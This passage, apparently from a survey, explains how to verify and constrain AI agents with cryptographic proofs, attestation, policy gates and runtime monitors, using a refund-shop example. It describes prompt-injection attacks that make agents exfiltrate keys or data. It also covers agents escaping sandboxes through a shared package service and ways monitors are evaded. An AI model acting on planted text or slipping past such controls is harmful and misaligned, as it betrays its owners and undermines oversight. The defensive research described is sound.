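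Grigor and colleagues prove that the whole scheme is complete and sound if the method for each component is, but only against attackers that every method can resist. An attacker who can forge evidence for the lookup tool can therefore forge the whole trace, no matter how strong the evidence for the model is.

An Agent Identity Document specifies what the verifier should expect. It lists the agent's model and every tool, with the method for checking each one. The document's hash serves as the agent's identifier. Self-declared A2A cards also describe an agent, but they provide no way to check its outputs.

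Each component can have a different kind of proof. Grigor and colleagues compare the options and give rough estimates of the time each takes relative to an ordinary run:

| Method | Suitable components | Whom the verifier trusts | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Very small models and tools that the host runs | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 100 to 10,000 |
| TEE that runs the component | Models and tools that the host runs | Chip maker and protected software | 1 to 1.3 |
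| TEE that relays calls (TEE proxy) | Outside services | Chip maker, protected software and the service | About 1 |
| Web Proof | Outside services | A notary and the service | 2 to 5 |
| Re-execution by a committee | Small programs that always give the same result | A majority of the committee | One run per member |

A Web Proof lets the host prove what a model supplier sent over an encrypted web connection. An ordinary connection can't prove this because both ends share the same secret keys, so the host could forge a reply and an outsider couldn't tell. A Web Proof adds a third party, called the notary, and the host cannot complete the connection without it. The notary never sees the readable text, but at the end it signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the exchange. The host can then show selected parts of the exchange to a verifier, who checks them against the signed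 commitment. The model supplier doesn't need to change anything.

Grigor and colleagues measured the time for one message with a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply. The last column gives the time for the 32nd message of a conversation.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
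| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

In short conversations, Web Proofs take less than three times as long as a direct call, which they report as typical. By the 32nd message, four of the five models they tested took more than three times as long, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long, because each request sends the whole conversation again. Summarising older messages would reduce the problem. A customer waiting for a refund might accept a delay of a few seconds, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task would slow down noticeably.

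They also built a trading agent that combines two of the methods. It fetches public market data through a TEE proxy and gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a Web Proof. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE proxy. They preferred the slower version because a proxy must handle the prompt and the access key in plaintext.

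The refund shop also has reason to hide parts of the trace, because a full trace contains the prompt, the access keys and perhaps another customer's data, which R3 protects. With selective disclosure, the shop could reveal the refund decision and hide the key. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing except that the message is authentic. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if a program that knows only the message could produce fake proofs that nobody can tell from real ones, since a real proof then can't contain any further information. Grigor and colleagues suggest that proofs about other proofs could eventually hide whole stretches of a trace, but they did not build this.

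Under VET, the host can still suppress a message, or run the agent repeatedly and publish only the answer it likes. If the refund agent wrongly turns down a valid complaint in one run out of ten, a dishonest shop would need about ten attempts to get a refusal with a valid proof. The host can also reuse an old proof, because VET does not guarantee that a proof is fresh. The verifier also has to trust the model supplier, since a Web Proof shows which server answered but not which weights it used.

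A valid trace can contain a policy violation. If a customer plants an instruction that causes the model to refund a stranger's card, VET will correctly confirm that the agent made the call. Checking R1 or R2 requires evidence about the rule.

### Turning a rule into equations

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach to each important action a proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The receiving system checks the proof before carrying out the action. This resembles proof-carrying code, except that the proof concerns one action instead of a program, so the agent can remain a black box.

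The policy has to become a predicate, which is a logical statement that is true or false of a given action. Gabbay then translates the predicate into arithmetic, in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false:

| Logic | Arithmetic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² | A square is 0 only if s and t are equal |
| A and B | A + B | Two numbers that are not negative add up to 0 only if both are 0 |
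| A or B | A × B | A product is 0 only if one of the factors is 0 |
| A for every entry in a list | The sum of A over the list | The same reason as for "and" |
| s < t | 0 if true, 1 if false | By definition |

For a single refund of a euros, R2 requires that a is at most 200 or that a manager has approved. Let p be 1 if the manager approved and 0 otherwise, and let c be 0 if a ≤ 200 and 1 if not. The rule translates to c × (p − 1)², which is 0 when the refund satisfies the rule. A refund of 150 euros without approval gives 0 × 1 = 0. A refund of 250 euros gives 1 × 1 = 1 without approval and 1 × 0 = 0 with it.

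The comparison c still has an "if" in it, while the cryptography works with additions and multiplications. A common solution is to make the prover write 200 − a in binary. Eight binary digits b₀ to b₇ can represent every whole number from 0 to 255 and no negative number. R2 then becomes these equations:

- p(p − 1) = 0, so p is 0 or 1.
- bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for each of the eight digits, so each digit is 0 or 1.
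- (1 − p)(200 − a − Σ bᵢ2ⁱ) = 0, where the sum is b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and so on up to 128b₇.

| Refund | p | What the last equation requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | The digits must add up to 50, which is 32 + 16 + 2 | Passes |
| 250 | 0 | The digits must add up to −50, which is impossible | Fails |
| 250 | 1 | Nothing, because 1 − p is 0 | Passes |

The equations for the separate digits may look unnecessary, but without them a cheating prover could set b₁ to −25 and get −50.

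The last row of the table shows a weakness in the equations, which let an agent set p to 1 without the manager's approval. The shop has to tie p to that approval. For example, further equations could allow p = 1 only if the prover has the manager's valid signature on this order number and amount. Including both details prevents the agent from reusing an approval for a different order.

A refund of −40 euros would pass, since 200 + 40 is below 256, so the shop should check that a is positive. R2 also limits the total per order, so the last equation should contain 200 − T − a, where T is the amount already refunded. T has to come from the payment records, because an agent that could choose T could set it to 0 and exceed the limit.

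### How a short proof can cover many equations

For one refund, it would be easier for the shop to send all these numbers to the verifier, who would check the equations directly. Cryptographic proofs become useful if the verifier must not see some of the numbers, or if there are too many equations to check. A *succinct* proof is short and quick to check even if the computation was long. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call such proofs "zero-knowledge" even when they hide nothing.

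Suppose the shop wants to prove that p was 0 or 1 in each of 1,000 refunds. The prover finds a polynomial P whose value at 1 is the first refund's p, whose value at 2 is the second refund's p, and so on up to 1,000. Every p satisfies p(p − 1) = 0 exactly if P(X)(P(X) − 1) is zero at all of these points. This is the case exactly if there is another polynomial Q with

P(X)(P(X) − 1) = Q(X)(X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − 1000)

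The prover commits to P and Q, so it can't change them later. The verifier then picks a random number r and checks the equation only at X = r. If even one p was, say, 7, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials of degree below 2,000, so they agree at fewer than 2,000 points. Proof systems typically choose r from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so a false claim has less than a 1 in 10⁷³ chance of passing. In practice the prover usually computes r itself, as a hash of its commitments, so the verifier doesn't need to send it.

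Gabbay's rule for "and" can fail in the many proof systems that calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, because the squares of nonzero numbers can then add up to zero. For example, 1² + 2² leaves no remainder after division by 5. Such systems have to keep the equations separate. Gabbay also points to newer systems that work with ordinary whole numbers.

The method extends to calculations with many steps. Gabbay's example is a table for powers, in which each column contains a base, an exponent, a result and a pointer to the column for the previous step. A table with only the column for 2² = 4 fails the check, although the result is correct, because the column it points to is missing. Once the table includes the columns for 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, it passes. A shop could prove a running total of refunds in the same way, with each column pointing to the column for the previous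 refund.

### A certificate for each action

Gabbay's certificate contains the policy's identifier, the proposed action, the public data the verifier needs, the identity of the approved checking key and settings, and the proof. The proof shows that private values exist, such as the binary digits and the manager's signature, for which the equations hold. The verifier doesn't have to see these values or repeat the agent's work.

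If the shop's payment provider required such a certificate, a hijacked agent could still propose a 250-euro refund, but it could not produce a valid proof for it without an approval. The provider would not need to know which model the agent used or who ran it.

Gabbay says that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one or that its translation into equations is free of bugs. For instance, if the shop had encoded only a limit on each refund, both refunds of 125 euros on the same order would have valid certificates. The proposal is also an outline. Gabbay proves that the arithmetic matches the logic, but reports no working system for agents and no proving times.

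### A working prototype for authorisation

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a small system of this kind and presented it at RootedCON, a security conference in Madrid, before writing the paper. They want a proof that a specific request by a specific agent was allowed, which a login or a delegated permission doesn't show. Their full definition has four conditions:

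- The prover knows the secret behind the agent's public identifier.
- The request is the one whose hash appears in the public statement.
- The context, such as the risk level or the state of the session, also matches a public hash.
- The policy allows this request in this context, given the agent's private attributes.

The public statement also contains a nonce and a time. A gateway checks the proof and rejects any repeated nonce, so nobody can use the same proof twice.

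The prototype has 531 equations and produces a proof 805 bytes long. In 20 runs on a desktop computer, it took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the private values, 352 to produce the proof, and 309 to check it. These times include starting the software for each measurement, so a service that stays running should be faster. Even without that speedup, the total of less than a second would be acceptable for a refund agent whose model takes several seconds to answer.

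The prototype covers only part of the definition. It leaves out the context, commits to a whole plan instead of a single request, and uses one fixed policy whose version number does not appear in the public statement. No independent expert has audited its equations. There are only 531 of them, so the prototype may not meet the second condition. Computing the plan's SHA-256 hash usually takes tens of thousands of equations, so these probably do not recompute it. If they include the hash without checking that it matches the plan, a dishonest prover could satisfy the policy with one plan and attach the hash of another.

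The definition itself has a gap like the one around p. None of the four conditions requires a trustworthy party to have signed the agent's private attributes, so an agent that can choose its own attributes could falsely claim to have a manager's approval.

The prototype's proof system, Groth16, fixes the random point r once, in encrypted form, during a set-up ceremony. Anyone who learned r could forge proofs. Each set-up also works for only one set of equations, so if the shop wrote the 200-euro limit into them and later raised it to 300, it would have to rebuild the equations and repeat the ceremony. It could avoid this by making the limit a public input.

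Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise that an agent's software may not carry out the request that was authorised. The agent could prove that a refund of 150 euros is allowed, and the harness could then send a call for 1,500. The proof can't prevent this because it was complete before the call. The researchers conclude that something trustworthy is needed at the moment of execution, such as a TEE or a signed receipt. If the payment provider checks the proof itself and pays exactly the amount in it, the harness can't switch the request, but then the provider has to be trustworthy.

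Circumstances can also change between the proof and the payment. If two copies of the refund agent act on the same order at once, each can hold a valid proof with its own nonce, and the gateway accepts both. The payment provider therefore has to compare T with its records when it pays.

### What it costs to prove the model's own work

A cryptographic proof could in principle cover the language model too. The model's owner would publish a commitment to the weights, then prove that those weights produce a given answer from a given prompt. Users could confirm that the supplier hadn't swapped in a cheaper model, and the weights would stay secret. Allen and colleagues describe three recent systems for language models: zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve. They consider DeepProve a sign that such proofs are becoming more practical, but still early-stage infrastructure and not a replacement for ordinary high-volume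 inference.

Grigor and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes 100 to 10,000 times as much computing as the computation it proves. At that rate, proving an answer that takes two seconds to compute would take between three minutes and five and a half hours. This range may be too low for large models, because they found that existing systems only handle models up to about the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. They also cite a proving time of about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, which has only 61,000 parameters. A Web Proof for a call to a model with 8 billion parameters took about three seconds, but it shows only what the supplier's server replied.

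These proofs take a lot of computation because the number of equations grows with the model. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word that it writes, whereas the version of R2 above has ten equations. Allen and colleagues report that long prompts make the problem worse, as do steps in the model other than simple multiplications and additions. Many systems also round the model's numbers to make the proof easier, so they prove the answer of a slightly different model.

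Replaying the computation takes less work, and some systems do so only when somebody objects, much as owners did in Vigna's scheme. In Allen and colleagues' version, the party that publishes a result deposits money, and others have a limited time to dispute it. A referee asks both sides for the state of their computation halfway through. If the two states match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving until a single step remains, which takes about 30 rounds for a billion steps, then carries out that step itself and penalises whichever side was wrong.

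Two honest parties who run the same language model on the same input may get different results. Graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, and rounding makes the order matter. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Allen and colleagues describe two remedies. Verde fixes the order of operations so that every machine gets identical results, and TAO accepts small differences within limits that its designers measured for each type of operation.

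Proofs that a much smaller model produced a given output are already in use or on trial. Allen and colleagues mention the company Qiro, which proves that a specified credit-risk model produced its lending scores, and a demonstration in which an agent's small model decides whether to authorise a payment. A shop could also prove the output of a small fraud detector, if that output controls enough money to justify the expense.

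A proof for the refund agent's large model would add little for R1 and R2, even if it took little compute to produce. If a planted instruction led the model to request a refund to a stranger's card, the proof would still confirm that the approved weights had produced that request, but no one could produce a certificate for R1.

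## Checking each action instead of the agent

If every refund passes through a policy gate, the gate enforces R1 and R2 even if a complaint has hijacked the refund agent or the supplier has swapped the agent's model. Some security researchers conclude that owners should put their effort into the gate and assume nothing about the agent.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that designers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, which may attempt anything but gets only what the system permits. The argument holds whether the model is honest, careless or deliberately backdoored, so it still applies after the supplier replaces the model. The researchers doubt that training alone can make a model safe enough, because attackers kept getting past attempts to harden image-recognition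 models and language models have followed the same pattern so far. If the shop adds a restriction to its explicit rules and changes nothing else, the gate still refuses everything it refused before, whereas retraining a model gives no such assurance.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters when a gate written in Lean sits between the model and its tools. They used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the results on DTap, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, for attacks typed directly to the agent and for ordinary tasks.

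| Model size | Attacks that succeeded: no gate / gate | Ordinary tasks completed: no gate / gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 46.7% / 3.3% | 20.2% / 10.3% |
| 2 billion | 53.1% / 3.4% | 31.9% / 11.3% |
| 4 billion | 71.6% / 7.5% | 59.8% / 11.7% |
| 9 billion | 74.4% / 11.0% | 67.4% / 12.8% |
| 27 billion | 40.3% / 3.7% | 74.9% / 18.1% |

The gate cut successful attacks to 11% or less for every model, but the agents also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The test policy let agents read the customer's records but approved no changes. In the telecom tasks, which needed no changes, the agents did as well with the gate as without it. The strict policy probably also explains much of the protection, since an agent that can't change anything can do less harm.

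The customer-service tasks of τ²-bench were a fairer test because their policy allowed changes, subject to 45 rules. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that broke the rules. With it, they made none, and the share of completed tasks fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%. A language model acting as judge still found breaches of the written policy in 6.5% of conversations with the gate, compared with 9.7% without it. The judge makes mistakes, and the rules cover only the part of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

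### The reference monitor

The idea of such a gate is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, considered computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not stop a user with a legitimate account from writing programs to get at other people's data. A hijacked agent is similar to such a user because it already has valid credentials.

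Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements, which apply to the shop's policy gate as follows:

| Requirement | What the shop needs | How the shop could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor is always invoked | Only the gate holds the payment credential | The agent finds a copy of the credential in an old log file |
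| Nobody can tamper with it | The agent can't write to the gate's code, its policy file or its record of past refunds | The agent can run commands under the same user account as the gate |
| It is small enough to verify completely | A short program that compares cards and adds up amounts | The gate asks a second language model for its opinion |

Anderson used the requirements to explain why a Honeywell computer of the time was insecure. Its hardware confined each user's program to that user's own memory. But when the operating system read or wrote data at a program's request, it did so with this check switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Teams of hired intruders had broken into the system several times. Anderson considered such teams a poor test,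 because the system's security is still unknown when a team finds no flaw.

A second language model fails the size requirement for a different reason. Nobody can state exactly which actions it will allow, and an attacker can write text that misleads both it and the agent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which applies Anderson's requirements to tool calls, points out that consulting a model also delays every decision. The paper's monitor needs only the text of the call and a ledger. Sankar and colleagues' 45 rules for τ²-bench take up 583 lines of Lean, which a person can read in an afternoon.

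### Verifying the gate

The shop still has to verify the gate. Anderson asked for a proof that the monitor's design is secure and a demonstration that the actual program matches the design. Static verification can now supply much of both. The proof about refund totals and the proofs in Tether are examples, and Sankar and colleagues proved that their program decides as its rules prescribe for every possible history of calls. The gate allows a call exactly if

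(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no rule failed to evaluate)

The last condition prevents the gate from approving a call just because data is missing. If the record of past refunds failed to load and the gate read the missing total as 0, it would treat a second refund of 125 euros as the first. Sankar and colleagues' gate refuses the call instead.

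A proof doesn't show that the shop is running the proved gate, so the shop still needs attestation. Attestation suits the gate better than the agent because the gate's code and policy file rarely change, and an auditor can read them and work out what they do. A customer can therefore learn something from a matching hash about how the shop handles refunds, as well as which files it is running.

Some parts of these systems must still be trusted. The guarantee of Sankar and colleagues holds if the gate reads the true state of the database and every consequential call goes through the gate. *Agenra* (2026) describes another monitor with a core proved in Lean. It lists as trusted the Python code that passes calls to that core, the behaviour of outside tools and the people who give approvals. The monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check whether the manager was right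 to give it.

### Asking the bodies that know the facts

A gate that sees only the tool call can't determine whether a manager approved a refund, because approval takes place outside the call. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes checking such facts the way institutions do. Before dispensing a controlled drug, a pharmacy needs evidence from separate authorities about the patient, the drug and the doctor's licence, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. In this model, called institutional attestation, the agent plans freely and collects the evidence, but has no power to carry out designated high-risk actions.

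Suppose a customer has already received 100 euros back on order 52 and now returns a lamp that cost 150. The total would be 250 euros, so R2 requires a manager's approval. The refund would proceed as follows:

1. The agent declares its intent, a refund of 150 euros on order 52, to a central program called the hub. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
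2. The agent takes the identifier to each body that holds one of the facts. Each body checks its own records and signs a statement containing the facts, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent hands the statements to the hub. The hub checks each signature against a key it registered in advance, confirms the identifier and the expiry time, and refuses the request if any statement is missing.
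4. The hub applies the policy to the signed facts. The same facts always give the same decision, and the hub refuses anything the policy doesn't permit.
5. If the policy permits the refund, the hub makes the payment itself or gives the agent a token that is good for this refund only.
6. The hub issues a signed receipt and adds the decision to a log.

| Who signs | Facts in the statement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
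| Payment provider | The card that paid, and 100 euros refunded so far | R1 and R2 |
| Approval system | Ms Weber approved 150 euros on order 52 | R2 |
| Staff directory | Ms Weber is a manager today | R2 |

The customer could write that a manager had agreed to the refund on the phone, and the agent might treat this as true. The agent still couldn't produce a valid approval, because it doesn't hold the approval system's signing key.

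The hub chains the log entries with hashes, as measured boot chains its measurements. This exposes an edit to a single entry, but the shop could rebuild the whole log, so an auditor should regularly get a copy of the latest hash. The auditor can then repeat any decision by checking the signatures and applying the policy again. A receipt can also support a later action. For example, the hub could let the agent email "your refund is on its way" only if the agent presents the receipt for that refund.

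Each signed statement has to name exactly what it covers. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example of an agent that releases software, the test system signs that the tests passed, but the sample statement doesn't name the version tested. If the test system let the agent choose the version, the agent could get a passing result for an old version and use it to release a new one. For the same reason, the approval for order 52 has to name the order and the amount, as it does in the table.

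Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can check who signed a fact but not whether the fact is true, and that a fact can change between the signature and the payment, although the expiry time limits this delay. If the shop runs all three systems, three signatures give little assurance to an auditor who distrusts it. Salfeld-Nebgen presents a proof of concept and worked examples but no measurements, and expects the extra steps to be too burdensome for routine actions. The shop might use the hub only when a refund takes the total above 200 euros.

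### Watching what an agent does on its machine

A gate can recognise the few kinds of request that the refund agent makes. But an agent that analyses data on a supercomputer runs commands, opens thousands of files and starts other programs, with all the permissions of the researcher who launched it. An attacker who plants text in a shared file can make the agent send out data from any of the researcher's projects. Li and colleagues built AEGIS for this problem and call their method behavioural attestation.

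Each agent gets a constraint profile that states what its job requires. The profile limits the files the agent may use, its network addresses and data volume, its tools, its running time and memory, and its exchanges with other agents. The researcher can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and binds it to the job's number so nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

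While the agent works, a small program in the operating system's kernel records six kinds of system call, which cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting and sending data over the network, and starting programs. Every second, a program on the same machine signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. AEGIS slows the agent down for a minor violation, cuts it off from shared storage for a moderate one, suspends the job for a severe one, and ends the job and revokes the credentials for a critical one.

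Li and colleagues tested four classes of attack, three times each, on a real machine:

| Attack | How it works | What AEGIS noticed | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Planted instructions in a project's data | Forbidden files and an unapproved network address | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Planted text in a temporary folder that another user's agent reads | Forbidden network use | 50 bytes |
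| Compromised tool | A tool's output contains instructions | Access to sensitive files, and data leaving | 519 bytes |
| Cooperating agents | One agent leaves data in a file, and another sends it out | Forbidden files, and one agent reading what another had just written | 503 bytes |

AEGIS detected every attack, with a median delay of about half a second. Each attack started halfway through a one-second reporting interval, which mostly explains the delay. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. The verifier used about 0.04% of a processor's time with the one-second interval.

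On recorded traces of the same four attacks, a filter against data leaks, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two. Software that looks for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time caught none. AEGIS caught three (75%) with its constraints alone, and all four once the researchers added signatures, which are patterns of known injection text. Each attack counts for 25 percentage points and the same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, so these percentages are less informative than they look. Removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through. The need for signatures is also a weakness, because attackers can disguise text to avoid known patterns, as Li and colleagues say of rival systems.

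AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

AEGIS assumes that the attacker starts without root access and that the kernel, the program collecting the evidence, the job scheduler and the verifier's keys remain intact. Software on the monitored machine signs the evidence, so someone who controlled its kernel could forge it. AEGIS also reacts after the first harmful step. That may be soon enough to stop someone copying a huge dataset, but 519 bytes can hold 32 card numbers, and a refund takes one call. R1 and R2 need a gate that approves or blocks each payment before it is made.

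### What the record has to contain

How well a monitor can enforce a rule about an agent's past actions depends on its record of those actions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks a sequence of events against rules in temporal logic. No agent ran during the study. The runs came mainly from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks in simulated banks and offices, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which several innocent-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful one.

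The monitor used five general rules, which all require approval before a risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an external email. It flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. It also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. Even the overall rate is far too high for a gate that blocks what it flags.

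The rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment in the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo. This was caused by the benchmark's format, not by an error in the logic. The user speaks only once, at the beginning, and never gets a chance to approve anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench, the user did give permission before the agent changed any data.

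A more specific rule helped where the record had enough detail. It resembles R1:

for every account p: if the agent pays p, then p appeared earlier as a known payee

When this rule replaced the general one on payments, the monitor flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44%, and still flagged 70.0% of attacks, down from 79.2%. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but pooled results from other models showed the same improvement.

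Attackers could also exploit the rule, because the monitor looked for known payees in text that an attacker could write. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary payee, the monitor cleared 94% of the runs it had flagged. They then changed the rule to accept an account as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made, which reduced the figure to zero. On records without the planted line, the two versions gave identical results, so detection and false alarms were unchanged, and ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the improved rule.

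A monitor for R1 should therefore take the card number from the payment records and never from the conversation. Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software record twelve facts about every event, including when it happened, where each value came from and which approval it relies on. Current attack collections lack most of the facts that R2 would need.

### Harm made of permitted steps

A sequence of calls can do damage even when each call satisfies the policy. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) finds that attacks through tools often take several steps, each of which may look harmless. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the developers of STAC report success rates above 90% for attacks built this way.

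The usual solution is to check each action against the history. For example, the running total in R2 counts two refunds of 125 euros together. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes rules about combinations of tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends the history to several agents by recording which message or result led to which call. AEGIS links agents through the files they share.

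This works for combinations that somebody has thought to forbid. Suppose a hijacked agent refunds 190 euros on each of ten orders from the same customer, who never returned anything. It has paid out 1,900 euros without breaking R1 or R2, so even a perfect record of its calls wouldn't show a violation. The shop would need another rule, such as a refund limit per customer or a requirement for a signed statement from the warehouse that the goods came back. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that institutional attestation doesn't stop an agent that splits a harmful plan into legitimate steps, and recommends that people review unusual patterns. Institutions have the same problem with a doctor who writes valid prescriptions for a bad purpose.

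An agent can also cause harm through what it writes. Kekatos and colleagues replayed a third collection, R-Judge, in which most of the unsafe cases involve harms such as bad advice or misinformation. Their rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe cases and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Likewise, a check on payments does not stop an agent from giving a customer false information about a refund.

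### Actions that avoid the check

A gate also can't block a call that never reaches it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted internet access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used it to exchange messages and make requests to the wider internet, and later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Critics see such incidents as evidence that capable agents will escape any system designed to contain them.

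The researchers reply that this system never met the requirement that the monitor is always invoked, since nobody checked what the package service did on the agents' behalf. Their diagnosis is convincing, but it would fit almost any escape, so it gives an owner little help in judging whether a system that hasn't failed yet meets the requirement. They admit that systems that do are difficult to build and validate, especially if they depend on large general-purpose services. Smaller gaps are also easy to miss. Claude Code asked its user before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran the network test "ping" without asking. Text planted in a code file could make Claude Code read secret keys and put them in the address that ping looked up, which sent them to the attacker.

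*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor placed where the agent's machine exchanges data with the outside world. If isolation closes every other route, everything the agent sends passes through the monitor, whether or not the agent made a tool call. But the monitor receives files and network messages, and has to work out whether one of them is a refund or contains a customer's address. Kairos therefore holds back the agent's effects until more of the run is visible, then decides whether to release them.

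The objection matters little for R1 and R2, because money leaves the shop through one payment provider. R3 is much harder to enforce, because a gate on the email function would cover only one of the many ways customer records can leave.

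## Whether knowing the code tells you how the agent will act

The policy gate protects R1 and R2 whatever the agent does. The shop still depends on the agent for everything the gate can't check, such as whether a kettle arrived broken or what the agent tells a customer. Advocates of attestation, including Forough and colleagues and the company OPAQUE, argue that trust in an agent has to start from a known build, meaning software whose measurement the owner has approved. Critics reply that an AI agent's behavior comes from the model's weights and the text it reads, so the agent can behave differently even if its code hasn't changed.

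### The critics' case

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents that can use outside tools, keep a memory and act with their user's permissions. They argue that these agents break four assumptions of ordinary security engineering:

- Developers can describe acceptable behaviour before release. An agent puts its behaviour together during the run, from the request, retrieved text, tool results and memory.
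- Review, testing and formal analysis before release can rule out unsafe behaviour. No limited set of tests covers new inputs and new combinations of tools.
- Compromise is an exception. In an agent with broad permissions and many outside suppliers, some compromise is a normal condition.
- Authority passes cleanly from one party to the next. Here it passes from the user to the model to a tool, and its meaning can shift at each step.

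In one example, a developer asks an agent to summarise bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud password, send it away and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's permissions, so the logs contain only normal-looking tool calls.

Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that correct cryptography implies correct conduct. If planted text hijacks an agent inside a TEE, the hardware faithfully runs the hijacked agent. A zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the agent has permission to read the database it is stealing from. They doubt that cryptography can ever prove an agent's intent.

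Both papers are right about the agent as a whole, but Chen and colleagues overstate the second point. The proof that the gate keeps refunds within the limit covers every input and every sequence of calls. Chen and colleagues also list attestation among the mature tools that research on agents has neglected, so they don't reject it.

An agent's behavior can change while its measured code stays the same, because of the supplier's choice of model, the text the agent reads, a hidden trigger in the weights, or the agent's memory.

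### A model that runs somewhere else

Many agents call a model through a supplier's service, so the measured software contains only the model's name and address. In the demonstration by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5.1 ran outside the protected machine, and the verifier had to decide whether to trust its supplier. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that a supplier advertises a model with 70 billion parameters but, deliberately or by mistake, answers with one from the same family that has 8 billion. An auditor has to detect the substitution even if the supplier tries to hide it, without accusing honest suppliers.

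An auditor can learn little from a single reply about which model wrote it. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a program on 90,000 prompts to distinguish the text of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters from that of six smaller models. It rejected 36.1% of the larger model's replies and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' replies. Well-known test questions don't work either, because a supplier can recognise them and use the right model only for those.

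SVIP, the method of Sun and colleagues, therefore requires the supplier to return evidence from inside the model:

1. A platform that connects users with suppliers trains a small network to predict a label from the advertised model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while reading a prompt. The network works well only on that model's numbers.
2. For each request, the supplier runs the first half of the network and returns its output, about 4 kilobytes, along with the reply.
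3. The user runs the second half and separately computes the correct label from the prompt and a secret that the supplier doesn't have.
4. If the two labels are close enough, the user accepts that the advertised model ran.

In tests with five advertised models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest supplier on 3.0 to 4.4% of requests. When a supplier substituted one of six smaller models, SVIP accepted it on less than 3% of requests. These errors average out over many requests. If a supplier substituted a small model in one request out of ten, about 26 of 200 requests would fail the check, compared with about 7 for an honest supplier. Each check took less than a hundredth of a second, while zkLLM took 803 seconds to produce a cryptographic proof for the same 13-billion-parameter model.

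The check needs the secret because, without it, an attacker could compute a passing answer without running any language model, and succeeded in 99.9% of attempts. A supplier who poses as many users can also collect secrets and learn to predict new ones. Sun and colleagues suggest retraining the network after 200,000 secrets, but by then their simulated attacker could recover 12 to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model.

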